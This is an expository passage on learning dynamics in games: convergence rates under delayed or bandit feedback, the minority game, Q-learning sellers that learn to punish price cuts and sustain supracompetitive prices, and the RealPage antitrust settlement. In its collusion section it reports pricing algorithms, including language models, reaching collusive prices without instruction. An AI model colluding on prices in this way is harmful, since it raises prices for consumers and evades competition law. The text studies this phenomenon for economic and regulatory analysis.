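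Against hostile opponents, the practical gain over running several copies may be small. Esposito and colleagues show that a refined version of the multiple-copy method also handles unknown delays and loses only a factor of about √(1 + ln(σ + 1)), or about 2.8 with 1,000 results outstanding. They prove that no way of dividing the rounds between copies can avoid this factor.

### What seeing the opponent's moves is worth

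All of the fast methods above use the exact payoff that every action would have earned. With that information and no delay, Cai and colleagues' learners converge to equilibrium in the last iterate at a rate of 1/t after t rounds. Each learner plays the running average of the strategies that optimistic Hedge would have used. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, a player can calculate the payoffs that optimistic Hedge needs from the payoffs against the opponent's averages.

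Suppose instead that each player sees only its own payoff from the action it chose. Average strategies can still approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(−1/2), but the strategies actually used must converge more slowly. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Harder Path* with a game in which the row player loses a point to the column player with these probabilities:

| | Left | Right |
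|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| **Bottom** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The number ε is small, may be positive or negative, and is unknown to the row player. The column player should choose Left half the time, whatever ε is, but the row player's equilibrium strategy is to choose Top about 59% of the time if ε = 0.05 and 43% if ε = −0.05.

If the column player plays its equilibrium strategy, Top and Bottom both lose exactly half the time, so the row player can't learn anything about ε from its results. If the column player instead chooses Left with probability 1/2 + δ, Top loses with probability 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε. The ε term changes this probability by only 2δε, which takes on the order of 1/(δε)² rounds to detect. So as the column player approaches equilibrium, the row player gets less of the information it needs to reach equilibrium too.

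Let g be the gap, the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best replies. If g must be small in every round, δ can be at most of order g, and the row player must detect values of ε of order g. This takes about 1/g⁴ rounds, so the gap after t rounds is of order t^(−1/4). If only the expected gap must be small, both players can make large deviations in a randomly chosen fraction g of rounds and learn from those rounds. They need about 1/g² such rounds, or 1/g³ rounds in total, so the expected gap is of order t^(−1/3).

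Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 100 million rounds at the rate t^(−1/4), one million at t^(−1/3) and 10,000 at t^(−1/2).

Algorithms now match both lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms reached rates of t^(−1/8), t^(−1/6) and then t^(−1/5). Fiegel and colleagues achieve t^(−1/3) in expectation by having the players share a random number at the start so that both explore in the same rounds. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) achieve t^(−1/4) with high probability in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*.

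Seeing the opponent's moves removes the obstacle in this game. The row player can look only at rounds in which Top met Left and estimate 2/3 − ε directly. This takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, even if the column player is already at equilibrium. In larger games, however, players near equilibrium may hardly ever choose some of the combinations they need to learn about. Hait, Li and colleagues (May 2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…*, illustrate this with the following losses for the row player:

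| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| **3** | 0 | ε | 0 |

The pair (3, 3) has a gap of 2ε, so the players need to know ε to judge it. They can learn ε only by playing (2, 3) or (3, 2), each of which has a gap of 1 + ε. The usual method for a single learner drops actions once they look bad, so it would drop the pairs needed to learn ε.

Hait and colleagues' algorithm keeps every action in use. It divides play into phases, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of a phase, each player uses the previous phase to estimate the payoff table, then computes the equilibrium of the estimated game with a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. The player uses its equilibrium strategy for the whole phase. Both players see the same moves and results, so they arrive at the same estimate without communicating.

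With high probability, the gap after t rounds is of order t^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. Average strategies achieve the same rate, so requiring players who see each other's moves to play well in every round does not worsen the dependence on t. The algorithm ignores everything before the previous phase, but the window it uses always covers between a quarter and half of the rounds so far. Its errors can therefore keep shrinking, which a window of fixed length would prevent.

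In simulations of two security games, where a defender protects targets from attackers, the algorithm had a consistently smaller gap than five alternatives over 10 million rounds. Four of these did not use the opponent's moves. The fifth did, but it explored by mixing in uniformly random actions, for which Hait and colleagues prove only a rate of t^(−1/4). The new algorithm's bound on the gap grows with the square of the number of actions, whereas the best known lower bound grows only with its square root. Hait and colleagues suspect that their bound can be improved.

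## The minority game: when a crowd reacts to the same recent outcomes

Learners who respond to old information can overshoot an equilibrium. If a large crowd responds to the same recent outcomes, its members can overshoot together, because they all move to the side that won last time, which then loses. The standard model of this effect is the minority game, which physicists derived from a problem posed by the economist Brian Arthur.

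Arthur's problem concerns El Farol, a bar with 60 seats and 100 potential customers who decide each week whether to go. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues, 2013) describes how each customer has a few rules for predicting attendance from recent weeks and follows the one that currently works best. If all customers used the same rule and it predicted a quiet night, they would all go and find the bar full. In Arthur's model, average attendance was nevertheless 60. Later work traced this to the unbiased mix of rules he had given the customers, not to their learning.

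### The rules, and three rounds by hand

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), Challet and Zhang reduced the problem to a choice between two sides. In each round, an odd number N of agents choose side 0 or side 1, and everyone on the smaller side wins a point. The agents then learn which side won but not how many agents chose it.

The last W winning sides form the history, so there are 2ᵂ possible histories. A strategy is a table that prescribes a side for each history. With W = 3, a table has eight rows, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. Each agent draws a few strategies at random, usually two, and keeps them for the whole game. After every round, a strategy gains a virtual point if it prescribed the winning side, even if the agent did not use it. Each agent plays its strategy with the most virtual points and tosses a coin if there is a tie.

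With W = 1, there are only four strategies. Always 0 and Always 1 ignore the history, Repeat chooses the side that won last, and Switch chooses the side that lost last. Here are five agents in a game where side 0 won just before the first round:

| Agent | Strategies | Round 1 (0 won last) | Round 2 (1 won last) | Round 3 (0 won last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Switch, Repeat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Switch, Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
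| C | Always 1, Repeat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | Always 1, Repeat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | Always 0, Repeat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Winning side** | | **1** | **0** | **0** |

In round 1, all strategies are tied, so the agents choose among theirs by coin toss. Side 1 wins, and Always 1 and Switch gain a virtual point each. In round 2, A and B use Switch and so choose side 0, while E tosses a coin and plays Repeat. Side 0 wins, and Always 0 and Switch gain a point each.

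Round 3 has the same history as round 1. Switch now has two points, Always 0 and Always 1 have one each, and Repeat has none. A, B, C and D follow strategies that prescribe side 1, which won the last time this history occurred, and they all lose. Only E wins, because neither of its strategies prescribes side 1 after a win for side 0.

### Volatility and the three regimes

Volatility measures how unevenly the crowd splits, so higher volatility means fewer winners. It is the average squared difference between the number of agents on one side and N/2, and dividing it by N makes crowds of different sizes comparable. If all agents chose sides by tossing coins, the volatility per agent would be 0.25. With 101 agents, the split would then typically be about five agents away from even, and an average of 46 to 47 agents would win each round, out of a possible 50.

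Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* (1997), found that the volatility per agent depends almost entirely on the ratio 2ᵂ/N, the number of possible histories divided by the number of agents. For N = 101:

| W | Possible histories | Ratio 2ᵂ/N | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | far above coin tossing |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | below coin tossing |
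| 10 | 1,024 | 10.1 | close to coin tossing |

At low ratios, agents crowd onto the same side and do much worse than if they tossed coins. As the ratio rises, volatility falls to a minimum and then climbs slowly back towards 0.25. In the simulations with 101 agents, the minimum was at W = 6, a ratio of 0.63. The minimum moves to lower ratios in larger crowds. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, calculated that an infinitely large crowd goes through a phase change, an abrupt shift in collective behaviour, at a ratio of 0.3374. Doubling the crowd therefore raises the W needed to reach this ratio by one round. A thousand agents need a W of about 8, and a million need about 18.

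The phase change also determines whether the history is useful. Below it, each side is equally likely to win after any history the agents can see, so no agent can win more than half the time in the long run. Above it, some histories favour one side, and some agents win more than half the time. Savit and colleagues noticed that below the phase change, histories slightly longer than the window still help predict the winner. In a game with W = 4 and 101 agents, the agents' own choices had removed every pattern that their strategies could use, so the last four winning sides did not help predict the next one, but the last five did.

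### Why crowds form, and when they cancel out

Savit and colleagues explain crowding by what happens when a history occurs a second time. Suppose side 1 won the first time. Every strategy that prescribes side 1 for this history then has an extra virtual point. An agent whose two strategies were otherwise tied now chooses side 1 if at least one of them prescribes it. Both prescribe side 0 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so about 75% of the agents choose side 1 and lose. The strategies that prescribe side 0 then gain a point, which levels the scores, so the third occurrence is like the first.

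With 101 agents, the split is therefore about 5 away from even at the first occurrence and 25 at the second. In a crowd 100 times larger, the gap grows tenfold at the first occurrence and a hundredfold at the second, because by then the agents no longer choose independently.

A longer window weakens this effect. Agents compare total scores, which include points from every history, so the latest point is less likely to decide which strategy is ahead. Agents are also less likely to hold the same strategies, because the number of substantially different strategies grows with W, to about 2ᵂ⁺¹. The 101 agents hold 202 strategies in total, which is about 25 copies of each distinct strategy for W = 2 and three for W = 5. For W = 10, there are 2,048 distinct strategies, most of which no agent holds.

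Hart's *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* explains volatility by this crowding among strategies. Every strategy has an opposite that picks the other side after every history, so the choices of an agent using one cancel those of an agent using the other. At low ratios, many agents follow the leading strategies and few follow their opposites. Near the phase change, the two groups are closer in size, and the split is more even than if agents tossed coins. At high ratios, hardly any two agents use the same strategy or opposite ones, so their choices add up like independent coin tosses.

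Chakraborti and colleagues explain the position of the phase change by counting conditions and adjustable numbers. For the history to be useless, the two sides must balance on average after each of the 2ᵂ histories, which gives 2ᵂ conditions. The agents can meet them by adjusting how often each one uses its first strategy, which gives N adjustable numbers. If these numbers had no limits, the phase change would be at 2ᵂ = N, a ratio of 1. But each number must stay between 0% and 100%, and at the phase change about 66% of agents have hit one of these limits and always play the same strategy. The other 34% are just enough to meet the conditions, so the ratio is 0.34.

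Agents with more strategies are less likely to get stuck. *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* puts the phase change for agents with S strategies at a ratio of about S/2 − 0.66. With four strategies each, the ratio is about 1.34, so a crowd of a given size needs a longer window to escape crowding.

### Does the history have to be real?

Cavagna, in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* (1998), tested whether the agents need to remember anything. In each round, he showed every agent the same random string of W zeros and ones instead of the real history. The strategies still earned points according to which side actually won. With 101 agents, the volatility was the same as with real histories for every W, including the minimum. When he gave each agent its own random string, the agents did as well as if they had tossed coins.

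An agent uses the history only to pick a row of its tables. If everybody uses the same row, agents with the same strategy make the same choice, and the choices of agents with opposite strategies cancel out. This happens whether or not the row describes the past. If everybody uses a different row, two agents with the same strategy may choose differently, and both crowding and coordination disappear. Cavagna concluded that W matters only because it sets the number of rows.

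Mansilla, in *Algorithmic Complexity in Minority Game* (1999), objected that volatility is too crude a measure, because the sequence of winning sides has a structure that depends on W. Challet and Marsili, in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* (2000), then found that, above the phase change, volatility itself is lower with real histories than with random ones. Each real history is the previous one with its oldest entry dropped and the new winner added, so 000 can be followed only by 000 or 001. If side 0 usually wins after 000, the game often stays there, and other histories become rare. The game then effectively uses fewer histories, which lowers the effective ratio and, on this side of the phase change, the volatility. Below the phase change, both sides win equally often after each history, so all histories are equally frequent, and Challet and Marsili found no difference in volatility.

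Coolen's *Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories* (2004) confirmed the first part with a theory of very large crowds. The phase change occurs at the same ratio for real and random histories, but above that ratio, real histories occur with unequal frequencies. In his simulation with 8,193 agents and a ratio of 2, the standard deviation of the frequencies was about 60% of their average.

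The second part did not hold in larger crowds. Ho, Man and colleagues, in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game* (2004), simulated up to 3,232 agents. At ratios below about 0.2, volatility was higher with real histories, and the gap widened as the crowd grew. Between 0.2 and the phase change, they saw no difference. They believe earlier simulations missed the gap because, with only 101 agents, it was smaller than the random variation between runs.

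They attribute this to real histories regularly resetting the game. When the crowd is large, a history's second occurrence usually has the opposite winner from its first. In a stretch of 2ᵂ⁺¹ rounds, each history therefore tends to occur twice, with one win for each side. For W = 2, the repeating sequence of winners 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 does this. Every strategy earns four points over these eight rounds, so all scores are level again and the agents can crowd again. Random strings come in a less regular order, with some recurring several times before others appear at all, so scores drift apart and agents are more likely to stick to one strategy.

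In *Effective memory of the minority game* (2006), Hung and Liaw added a third version, in which all histories take turns in a fixed order. In the crowded regime, this version was the most volatile, followed by the version with real histories and then the one with random histories. A recurring history attracts a large crowd only if the points from other histories have mostly cancelled out. In a fixed rotation, these points have cancelled almost completely by the end of every second pass.

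Cavagna was therefore right about the main effect. All three versions have crowding at low ratios, a minimum in volatility, and near-random play at high ratios, and these features come from agents responding to the same signal. The real sequence of outcomes changes the size of the effect, reducing volatility above the phase change and increasing it well below.

### What the model leaves out

The agents ignore their own influence on the result. In round 1 of the example, A chose side 0, side 1 won with two agents, and A gave Switch a virtual point for prescribing side 1. But if A had followed Switch, side 1 would have had three agents and lost. Ordinary regret holds the other players' moves fixed, but these agents also treat the winning side as fixed.

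In a large crowd, an agent that ignores its own influence on the outcome makes only a small mistake, but the mistake always favours the strategy the agent is not using, so it does not average out. Challet and colleagues showed that agents who correct for it reach a Nash equilibrium with much lower volatility. Below the phase change, even a tiny correction reduces volatility by a definite amount. Each agent then stays with one strategy, and real histories settle into a loop of only a few of the 2ᵂ possibilities. This reduces volatility further, so using real rather than random histories matters more for these agents.

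The strategies are also fixed, and *Evolution in Minority Games I* reports that results change substantially when agents can replace them. Challet and Zhang regularly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. If one of the copied strategies could change at random, the fluctuations shrank over time. With exact copies, the population became nearly uniform and waste was very large. In another experiment, copies could have a slightly longer or shorter window. The average window grew from W = 2 because agents with longer windows win more against agents with shorter ones, and then it levelled off.

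Although agents see only the last W rounds when they choose, their scores include every round since the start. In the crowded regime, an initial bias towards some strategies can therefore affect volatility permanently. Challet, Marsili and De Martino, in *Stylized facts in minority games with memory* (2004), let old points fade, so that scores depended mostly on recent rounds. This removed the dependence on the starting scores and increased volatility. In a version where agents could sit out, fading scores reduced fluctuations at first, but much larger ones appeared long after the agents had forgotten the early rounds.

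Agents make crowding worse by always switching immediately to the leading strategy. Chakraborti and colleagues report that if agents instead choose between their strategies with probabilities that change slowly enough, volatility is below the coin-tossing level at every ratio. Agents can do better still without any strategy tables. Under a rule from Reents and others, winners stay put and losers switch sides with a small fixed probability. If that probability is about 1/N, the crowd reaches a nearly even split in a number of rounds proportional to log N. Agents need to know only whether they won and roughly how large the crowd is.

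Dhar and others found a faster version for agents who also know the exact split. If 60 of 101 agents are on side 0, it has 19 more than the other side, and each loser switches with probability (19 − 1)/(101 + 19) = 15%. On average nine agents move, which would make the next split 51 to 50.

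## Q-learning sellers that see only last round's prices

In a large crowd, one agent's choice has little effect on what the others do next. With only two learners, each one's last move is half of what the other observes, so each can respond to what the other just did. Competition authorities care about this because many firms now let software set their prices. Two pricing programs that learn to answer a price cut with a price cut can keep prices high without any agreement between the firms, and antitrust enforcement mostly targets explicit agreements.

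The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest version of the problem. Cooperating stands for keeping the price high, and defecting for undercutting the rival.

### Why one round is enough to punish

*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) analyses two Q-learners in this game. The payoffs it covers include the case where each player gets 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

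A Q-learner with W = 0 has only one state and two Q-values, one per action. Both actions lead back to that state, so the future term in the update, γ max Q(s′, b), is the same for both. Only the immediate payoffs differ, and defecting always gives the higher payoff.

With W = 1, the state is the pair of actions from the last round. There are four states and eight Q-values, and a player's action now helps to determine the next state. If the other player treats those states differently, the Q-value of defecting comes to include the other player's reaction. A policy assigns an action to each of the four states, which gives 16 policies. Only three of them can be a Nash equilibrium when both players use the same one:

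| Policy | Both cooperated | Only I defected | Only the other defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |

If both players use win-stay, lose-shift and one defects, the defector gets 1 instead of 0.8. In the next round both defect and get 0.1, and after that they cooperate again. The defector gains 0.2 now and loses 0.7 one round later, so defecting is unprofitable if 0.7γ > 0.2, that is, if the discount factor γ is above about 0.29.

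Grim trigger also punishes defection, but its rule never restores cooperation afterwards. This matters because Q-learners explore. A player that picks a random action in 10% of rounds departs from its policy in 5% of them. Two grim-trigger players therefore leave mutual cooperation with a probability of 9.75% per round and return only when both cooperate by accident, with a probability of 0.25%. As a result, they spend only 2.5% of rounds in mutual cooperation, compared with about 82% for two win-stay, lose-shift players with the same exploration.

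### When cooperation lasts

Earlier studies usually let exploration fade to zero, so the players eventually settle on one pair of policies. Meylahn and Schäfer keep exploration and the learning rate constant, since a program that has to adapt to a changing market can't stop exploring. The players then keep switching policies, so the question is what share of the time they spend on cooperative ones.

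The prediction is based on how hard it is to leave each equilibrium. A player abandons a policy when the order of its two Q-values reverses in some state, most likely the one where the values are closest. If both players always defect, a player who cooperates once loses 0.1. If both use win-stay, lose-shift and γ = 0.8, a player who defects once loses 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.36. The second gap is larger, so a run of misleading rewards is less likely to close it. Without exploration, the two gaps are equal at γ = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

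With exploration at rate ε, the boundary is

γ* = 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε) [2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)])

where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection, T the lone defector's payoff and S the lone cooperator's. Cooperation should dominate when γ is above γ*. With T = 1, S = 0 and P = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Payoff from mutual cooperation | ε = 1% | ε = 10% | ε = 20% |
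|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.85 | none |

"None" means the formula gives a value above 1, so no discount factor is high enough. More exploration makes cooperation harder because it sets off more unintended punishments.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, running each from ten starting points for 200 million rounds. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and a rule that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.5. The boundary scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill more than half of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would. Near the boundary, only one player cooperates in many of the rounds, and the two players take that role about equally often. Crossing the boundary therefore means that mutual defection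 no longer fills most rounds, but not necessarily that the players fully cooperate.

Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, if the learning rate is small enough, play keeps returning to every pair of policies in which each is a best reply to some policy. Their formula requires a rate below 0.0004 at the discount factors they simulated, but their simulations used rates of 0.1 to 0.2, so the proof doesn't cover them. They only conjecture that the share of time play spends at each pair settles at a value that doesn't depend on the starting point. When they lowered both the learning rate and exploration to 0.025, the prediction score for cooperative policies fell from above 0.9 to 0.82, because 200 million rounds were no longer enough to erase the effect of the starting point.

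### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Pricing programs choose among many prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that started most of the current debate. In it, two sellers offer similar but not identical products. When one raises its price, some of its customers switch to the rival and others buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the sellers set their prices at the same time in every round.

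The two benchmarks are the competitive price, about 1.47, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price, about 1.92, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit. Each seller chooses from 15 equally spaced prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. With W = 1, the state is last round's two prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 Q-values.

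The sellers know nothing about demand or each other at the start. They set prices at random at first, and the probability that a seller picks a random price then declines exponentially. In the main experiment, it is about 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions per experiment and stopped a session when neither seller's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

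They measure the outcome by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

Here π is the average profit per seller after learning, πN is a seller's profit at the competitive price (about 0.22 a round in this market), and πM is a seller's profit at the monopoly price (about 0.34 a round). Δ is 0 for full competition and 1 for perfect collusion.

The average gain was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32. It stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades. The final prices varied from session to session. In 64% of sessions both sellers ended with constant prices, in 24% they alternated between two pairs of prices, and in the rest prices followed longer cycles.

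### What happens after a price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the sellers could have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. After that, both sellers followed their learned policies.

After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own in the next round. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. Once the profit lost during the recovery is counted, the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost the seller that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profits on average.

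After a small forced price cut, both sellers priced below the forced price in the next round. If they had merely been drifting back to their usual level, they would have raised their prices, so the further drop looks like punishment. Punishments were also harsher under the learning parameters that gave higher profits, with a correlation of 76%.

The punishment lasts several rounds although the sellers remember only one, because each pair of low prices leads them to set a slightly higher pair in the next round, until they are back at their original prices. In one session that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, this path took six rounds on average and at most 18. In 92% of sessions, all 225 states eventually led back to the long-run prices. The sellers never learned grim trigger, since any exploratory price cut would have trapped them in a price war.

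About half of the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each seller's policy was a best reply along the path of prices the sellers reached. In the other half, the sellers were close to one. Averaged over all sessions, switching to a best reply would have raised a seller's long-run profits by only 0.2%.

### Other windows and other markets

With W = 0, the profit gain fell to slightly above the level the coarse price grid produces by itself. Neither benchmark price is on the grid, and sellers that rounded the competitive price up would show a gain of about 12%. Sellers without memory cannot punish, so competitive pricing is their only equilibrium. Lowering the discount factor also reduced the gain, to 16% at γ = 0.35, although it rose a little at still lower values. Calvano and colleagues attribute this rise to the update rule, in which a lower γ also gives more weight to new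 information.

Their article lists longer memory (W = 2) among its robustness checks but leaves the results to a supplement. Two remembered rounds contain four prices, which makes 15⁴ = 50,625 states and 759,375 Q-values, 225 times as many as with W = 1. Under the main experiment's schedule, random exploration alone visits each state-action pair about 20 times with W = 1, but far less than once on average with W = 2. With a longer window, sellers could in principle use more elaborate punishments, but they have much less chance to learn any of them.

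Adding sellers enlarges the table in the same way. Four sellers with W = 1 also have 759,375 Q-values each, and their profit gain was 56%, compared with 64% for three sellers and 85% for two. Part of this decline comes from too little exploration, since three sellers that explored longer reached about 75%. The gain was 70% with 100 possible prices instead of 15, and between 70% and 80% when demand varied randomly and sellers could not see the changes in advance. The largest drop in these variations, to below 60%, occurred when a rival entered and left the market at random.

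### Whether it is collusion at all

The most obvious objection is that learning takes too long. At the middle of the parameter grid, sellers needed 850,000 rounds on average before their policies settled, or eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise well before learning ends, and that a firm could train its program in simulation first. To test how well such training carries over, they paired trained sellers with ones they had not trained against and switched exploration off. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination was specific to the original pair. The gain then recovered to somewhat below 85% in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

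Language models weaken the objection further because they are already trained before they start setting prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in a simulated market. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. A later section covers language models in repeated dilemmas.

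A deeper objection is that learners can end up with high prices through poor exploration alone. Consider two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma with W = 0, γ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. Both have been defecting, and each values defecting at 0.1 and cooperating at 0.05. If both happen to try cooperating in the same round, each gets 0.8, and its estimate for cooperating rises to 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.125. That is above the 0.1 for defecting, so if exploration has ended, both players cooperate forever. They do so because their estimates of defecting are out of date, having been learned while the other player was also defecting, and not because either player punishes defection. A player that kept exploring would need about 15 trials of defecting against a cooperator to raise that estimate above 0.8.

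This kind of failure does occur. Calvano and colleagues cite Waltman and Kaymak (2008), whose Q-learners set quantities instead of prices. Learners with neither memory nor concern for the future still kept output low, more so than learners with both. Meylahn and Schäfer review work by Abada and Lambin, who identify fading exploration as a key cause of cooperative patterns in simulated markets and argue that the apparent punishments may also be a by-product of learning.

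Pricing also depends on what a seller learns about the prices it did not choose. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) compared programs that learn only the profit from the price they set with programs that also calculate what every other price would have earned. When the programs gave no weight to future profits, those that evaluated every price priced competitively, while the others could end up close to the monopoly price. As in the hand example, a seller that sees only its own results can keep an outdated estimate indefinitely.

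In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply that the difference comes from how the programs explore. A program explores mechanically if, for example, its initial estimates are too high, so each price earns less than estimated and the program tries another until no estimate is too high. They maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive policies. The 2020 results support this, since those sellers explored at random and priced almost competitively when punishment was impossible.

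In Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, cooperation can dominate even though exploration never stops, which answers the point about fading exploration. But their game has only two actions, and they stress that a firm would also need a reason to choose such a program before the result could count as algorithmic collusion. *Self-play Q-learners can provably collude in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025), which they cite, derives conditions for moving from defection to cooperation under self-play, where a single learner's values drive both players. Together, these results make it hard to dismiss every case as a learning failure. They are much weaker evidence of how often real pricing programs would collude, because that depends on design choices such as exploration schedules and price grids.

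### Late and blurred prices

All these sellers see their rivals' latest choices exactly. A delay would weaken punishment. Suppose that both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma above see only the choices made d + 1 rounds earlier, and play win-stay, lose-shift on those. The game then splits into d + 1 interleaved games, like the interleaved algorithms for delayed feedback in rock-paper-scissors. Defecting gains a player 0.2 now and loses 0.7 after d + 1 rounds, so it is unprofitable if 0.7 × γ^(d+1) is more than 0.2. The discount factor γ needed to deter defection rises from 0.29 without a delay to 0.53 with d = 1, 0.73 with d = 3 and 0.90 with d = 11.

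An ordinary Q-learner would have trouble finding this equilibrium, however patient it was. Its update values an action by the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. With any delay, the next state shows a round that had already ended when the learner chose, so on average that state has the same value whether the learner cooperated or defected. The Q-values then differ only by the immediate payoffs, and defection has the higher value in every state. To connect its defection with the punishment, the learner would need its state to include its own latest moves, which it knows without delay.

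Q-learning sellers can still learn to collude, given enough time, when they see only a noisy signal of their rivals' choices. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), the same four economists who ran the pricing experiment showed each firm only the market price, which depended on every firm's output and on random demand. A low price could mean that a rival had cheated or that demand was weak. The firms learned to respond to low prices with price wars of limited length, even when weak demand had caused the low prices.

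### Watching three or four neighbours

The number of other agents a learner observes can also vary. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 Q-learners on a square grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with k neighbours. A player's state was the number of neighbours who cooperated in the last round, so W = 1 and there were k + 1 states. Each player chose one action for all its neighbours and received the average payoff from those games. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1, and mutual defection gave each 0. When only one player cooperated, the defector got 1.1 and the cooperator got −0.1.

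After two million rounds, cooperation was highest when players had three neighbours. It was lower with one or two, and it declined as the number of neighbours rose from three towards the maximum of 12. With three neighbours, spells of cooperation lasted about six rounds and spells of defection about 15, which implies that players cooperated in a little under 30% of rounds. On networks where some players have many more connections than others, cooperation peaked among players with four connections, and the most connected players almost never cooperated.

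Ku and colleagues explain the decline at large k by the number of states. A player with 12 neighbours has 13 states and rarely visits the ones where most neighbours cooperate, so its Q-values for them stay unreliable and it keeps switching between actions. A higher learning rate helped players with many neighbours, who have few samples per state, and hurt those with few neighbours, which supports this explanation. The discount factor mattered more. At γ = 0.7 or below, cooperation was negligible for every k, as expected if cooperation depends on future reactions.

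The result is weaker evidence about information than it seems, because players see the same neighbours they play against, so adding neighbours changes the game as well as the view. With 12 neighbours, a player who defects to punish one of them also punishes the other 11, and each neighbour feels only a small part of the punishment. Each player on the grid drew its neighbours separately, so with k = 1 the neighbour a player watches is usually watching somebody else and cannot respond to it. Isolating the effect of information would require fixing each player's partners and varying only how many of them it sees.

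### Year-old data for rental software

A US antitrust settlement imposes a delay on some of the data that pricing software can learn from. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used competing landlords' confidential data, such as signed leases and occupancy forecasts, and aligned their rents. The two sides proposed the settlement on November 24, 2025.

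The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the terms distinguish between training a model and running it. When the software recommends a rent, it generally may not use competitors' non-public data of any age, with narrow exceptions such as using the history of a building in another metropolitan area if a landlord lacks two years of its own. In training, RealPage may use non-public data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in effect. Lease data at least 16 months old automatically count as inactive.

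The rule does include the 12-month limit, but it also bars RealPage from training on non-public rents, except in one model that predicts whether tenants will renew after receiving an offer. Its existing models may distinguish between states but not smaller areas, and future models trained on non-public data must not distinguish between places within the country.

The government defended its deal with RealPage against criticism from a pro-enforcement group (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A federal judge in North Carolina then approved the deal (Dixon, May 19, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. WSOC-TV in Charlotte reported that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing and that North Carolina's own case was continuing.

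The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a landlord in the same case, is stricter in one respect. Filed in July, it bars the company from training its own software on other companies' non-public data, however old. Willow Bridge may still use outside products that meet the RealPage terms.

The experiments bear only indirectly on this rule. Calvano and colleagues' sellers learned to collude from posted prices alone, and the settlement leaves public data, including advertised rents, available without delay. Two landlords could comply fully while their separate programs tracked each other's advertised rents and learned to punish rent cuts. The sellers in the experiments also learned independently, whereas the complaint concerned many landlords using one company's models.

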